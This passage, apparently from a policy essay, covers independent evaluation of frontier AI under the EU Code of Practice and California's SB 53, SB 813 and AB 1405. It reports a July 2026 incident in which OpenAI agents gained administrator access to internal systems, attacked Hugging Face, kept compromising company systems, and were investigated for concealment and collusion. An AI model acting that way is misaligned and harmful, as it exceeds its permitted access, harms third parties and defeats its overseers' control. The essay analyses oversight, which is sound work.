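
The developer chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It could still turn down a critic it distrusts, and the critic could then use the criteria to argue to the AI Office that the refusal was unjustified.

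Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. The company can't use that procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

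It is less clear whether this promise protects a researcher who tests the public product through an ordinary account. The company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, and the researcher could lose the account. A researcher who plans a long series of tests should therefore apply for access first.

### How the AI Office would judge independence

A developer can call an evaluator independent even if the evaluator gets most of its income from that developer. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts from 19 organisations took part.

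The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, summarises the result. The AI Office wants evaluators to be experts in the risk they test for, to have the skills to run evaluations, and to be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal, but they asked the Office to clarify the scoring system and suggested criteria for financial and management independence.

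Financial independence will be difficult to assess. For example, if an evaluator takes no fee but accepts free use of a developer's models, the AI Office has to decide whether that counts as financial influence. A very strict rule could exclude most of the organisations able to do the work, and more developers could then rely on the exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one.

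The office describes the report as its current view, which may change, and aims to share at least parts of the scoring system. It doesn't appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. If the office published the whole system, outsiders could score the evaluators named in a system card and tell the office if a developer had chosen a weak one.

The system would apply to evaluators whom developers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded from the workshop the experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. Under Article 92 of the AI Act (European Commission edition), these experts must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel. They don't need the developer's consent, but they can't start an evaluation themselves.

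### What SB 53 asks for

SB 53 gives nobody a right to test a model. It only requires large frontier developers to disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and a developer that uses none could probably comply by saying so. But if a developer promises outside testing in its framework, that promise is binding.

California's vetoed *SB 1047* would have gone further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026 and to keep an unredacted copy of the audit report. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the state could by now have started to set up mandatory audits if the bill had passed.

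### The METR and Redwood investigation

Without such a duty, the outside investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident depended on OpenAI's agreement. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's premises in late July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, sets out their terms.

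OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose to start on the day a model first gained administrator access to an internal system and end on the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators did not have permission to check whether the start date was right.

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

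The investigators agreed to leave out:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were effective.

The dates also excluded activity that OpenAI had described publicly. It had said that similar activity had occurred in training since May, and that agents kept compromising its own systems after 13 July.

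These terms determined which of OpenAI's claims the investigators could contest. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they could contradict the company about what its agents did during the attack. They couldn't judge whether its safeguards had been adequate, whether managers had missed warnings or whether the fixes would work. They also didn't see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

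California's lawsuit covers much that the METR report's agreed scope left out. The report couldn't establish whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or how often it had lost control of its agents, because the investigators had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or look for a broader pattern. Calvin told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's "organizational failures".

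OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from what the evaluators published, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's report states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That makes hidden censorship of the main findings unlikely, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000, and used them to analyse the transcripts. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident.

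METR also wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

OpenAI deserves a lot of credit for cooperating, since neither SB 53 nor the Code gave METR a right to investigate this incident. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, and I agree that it was an excellent way to find out how the agents behaved. It was a much weaker check on the company, because OpenAI decided which parts of its own conduct the investigators could examine. Air crash investigators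 in the United States, by contrast, set their own scope and can subpoena records.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

Governor Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. They concern the people who check AI systems, and they put California's Government Operations Agency in charge of the rules.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Official recognition of expert evaluators | A public registry of AI auditors |
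| Main deadline | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |
| Must evaluators or auditors join? | No | Yes, from 1 January 2029, to audit compliance controls |
| Must developers hire one? | No | No |
| Who receives the findings? | Not specified | The audited company |

SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates the status of "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must develop criteria for granting this status and procedures for withdrawing it, for example after misrepresentations, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

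A recognised organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. It must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance. The law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any model, so a challenger could learn a lot about the evaluator without learning what it found.

An earlier, much more ambitious version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that meets an identified standard is relevant in such a case but doesn't decide it. This is better for challengers because they don't have to overcome a legal presumption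 based on a certifier's work.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would presumably count. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the law, which requires the auditor to report on:

- the results and the evidence for them;
- any deficiencies, with possible remedies where appropriate;
- whether the company followed the internal safety standards that the audit covered;
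- the limits of the audit, including any important information or access the auditor lacked.

A list like this would have made METR's limits easy to see even if METR hadn't volunteered them. But under AB 1405 the report goes only to the audited company, and no one has to publish it or give the state a copy. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting evidence for at least ten years, so the Attorney General could still demand them in an investigation. A developer that kept repeating a claim after its own auditor found it false would have a weak good-faith defence under SB 53, but it could avoid that risk by not commissioning an audit.

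Members of the public will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. AB 1405 also forbids auditors from punishing employees who report violations of its rules. Outsiders could use these provisions to challenge an audit only if they learned that it was careless or dishonest.

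From 2029 the law bars any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered audit, paid or unpaid, so watchdog groups might have to register too. A group that compares a published framework with a system card probably doesn't have to register, because the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, and its reporting rules are written for audits in which the company cooperates. The agency could settle the question through its power to adopt regulations.

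### Proposals for compulsory oversight

Newsom moved towards compulsory oversight soon after signing these laws. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported on 18 September that his new executive order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In the order, Newsom brought together experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, and asked how the state and companies could make sure someone could shut down a dangerous model.

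The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on 18 November. It contains recommendations, and none of them is law. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes that:

- the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies;
- companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment;
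- companies report more kinds of safety incident and develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models;
- the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement.

Compulsory testing during training would fill the largest gap in SB 53, because evaluators could examine a model before its developer made any public claim about it. Outsiders would benefit most if the state received the results and the public could read at least a summary.

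Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation, and that safety advocates supported the plan. The legislature could still narrow the plan, as it narrowed SB 53.

### Cost, capture and security

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the registry bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency recover reasonable costs through registration fees. Testing models throughout training would cost far more than running a registry. METR's six-day investigation used about $400,000 of computing. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to. If the state set standards for all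 AI companies, it could require the most expensive tests only for the most capable models.

Another objection is that there is no agreed way to audit an AI model. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of a July 2025 hearing, describes divided testimony on AB 1405, and the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature without audit standards. The final law partly addresses this objection by requiring auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Even without an agreed standard, an auditor can establish whether a company ran a test it claimed to have run.

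Capture is a more serious problem. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to please it. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own auditor. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

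California's laws address only some of auditors' conflicts of interest. They forbid payment that depends on the audit's result, and they bar auditors from judging their own work or seeking a job with the company during an audit. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but the final law dropped that rule.

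People in this field often change employers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note in their Carnegie report on SB 53 that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, but they make strict independence rules harder to apply. If California makes testing compulsory, it should copy the Gujarat experiment by assigning the evaluators itself and paying them from a fund that developers finance.

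Developers are also right to worry about security, because every outsider with access to an unprotected model or its weights is another person thieves could target. Evaluators also make mistakes. Anthropic says one caused its July incidents by leaving a test environment connected to the internet. Testing at the developer's premises reduces the risk of theft but makes evaluators depend more on the company for data and equipment, as METR's team did. A secure facility run by the state would avoid this dependence, but it would take time and money to build.

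The proposed shutdown power raises a different safety problem, because a mistaken order could cut off hospitals or other services that rely on a model. A statute could reduce this danger by requiring officials to state their evidence, limiting the order to a few days and giving the developer a quick hearing before a judge. A shutdown order also couldn't recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded.
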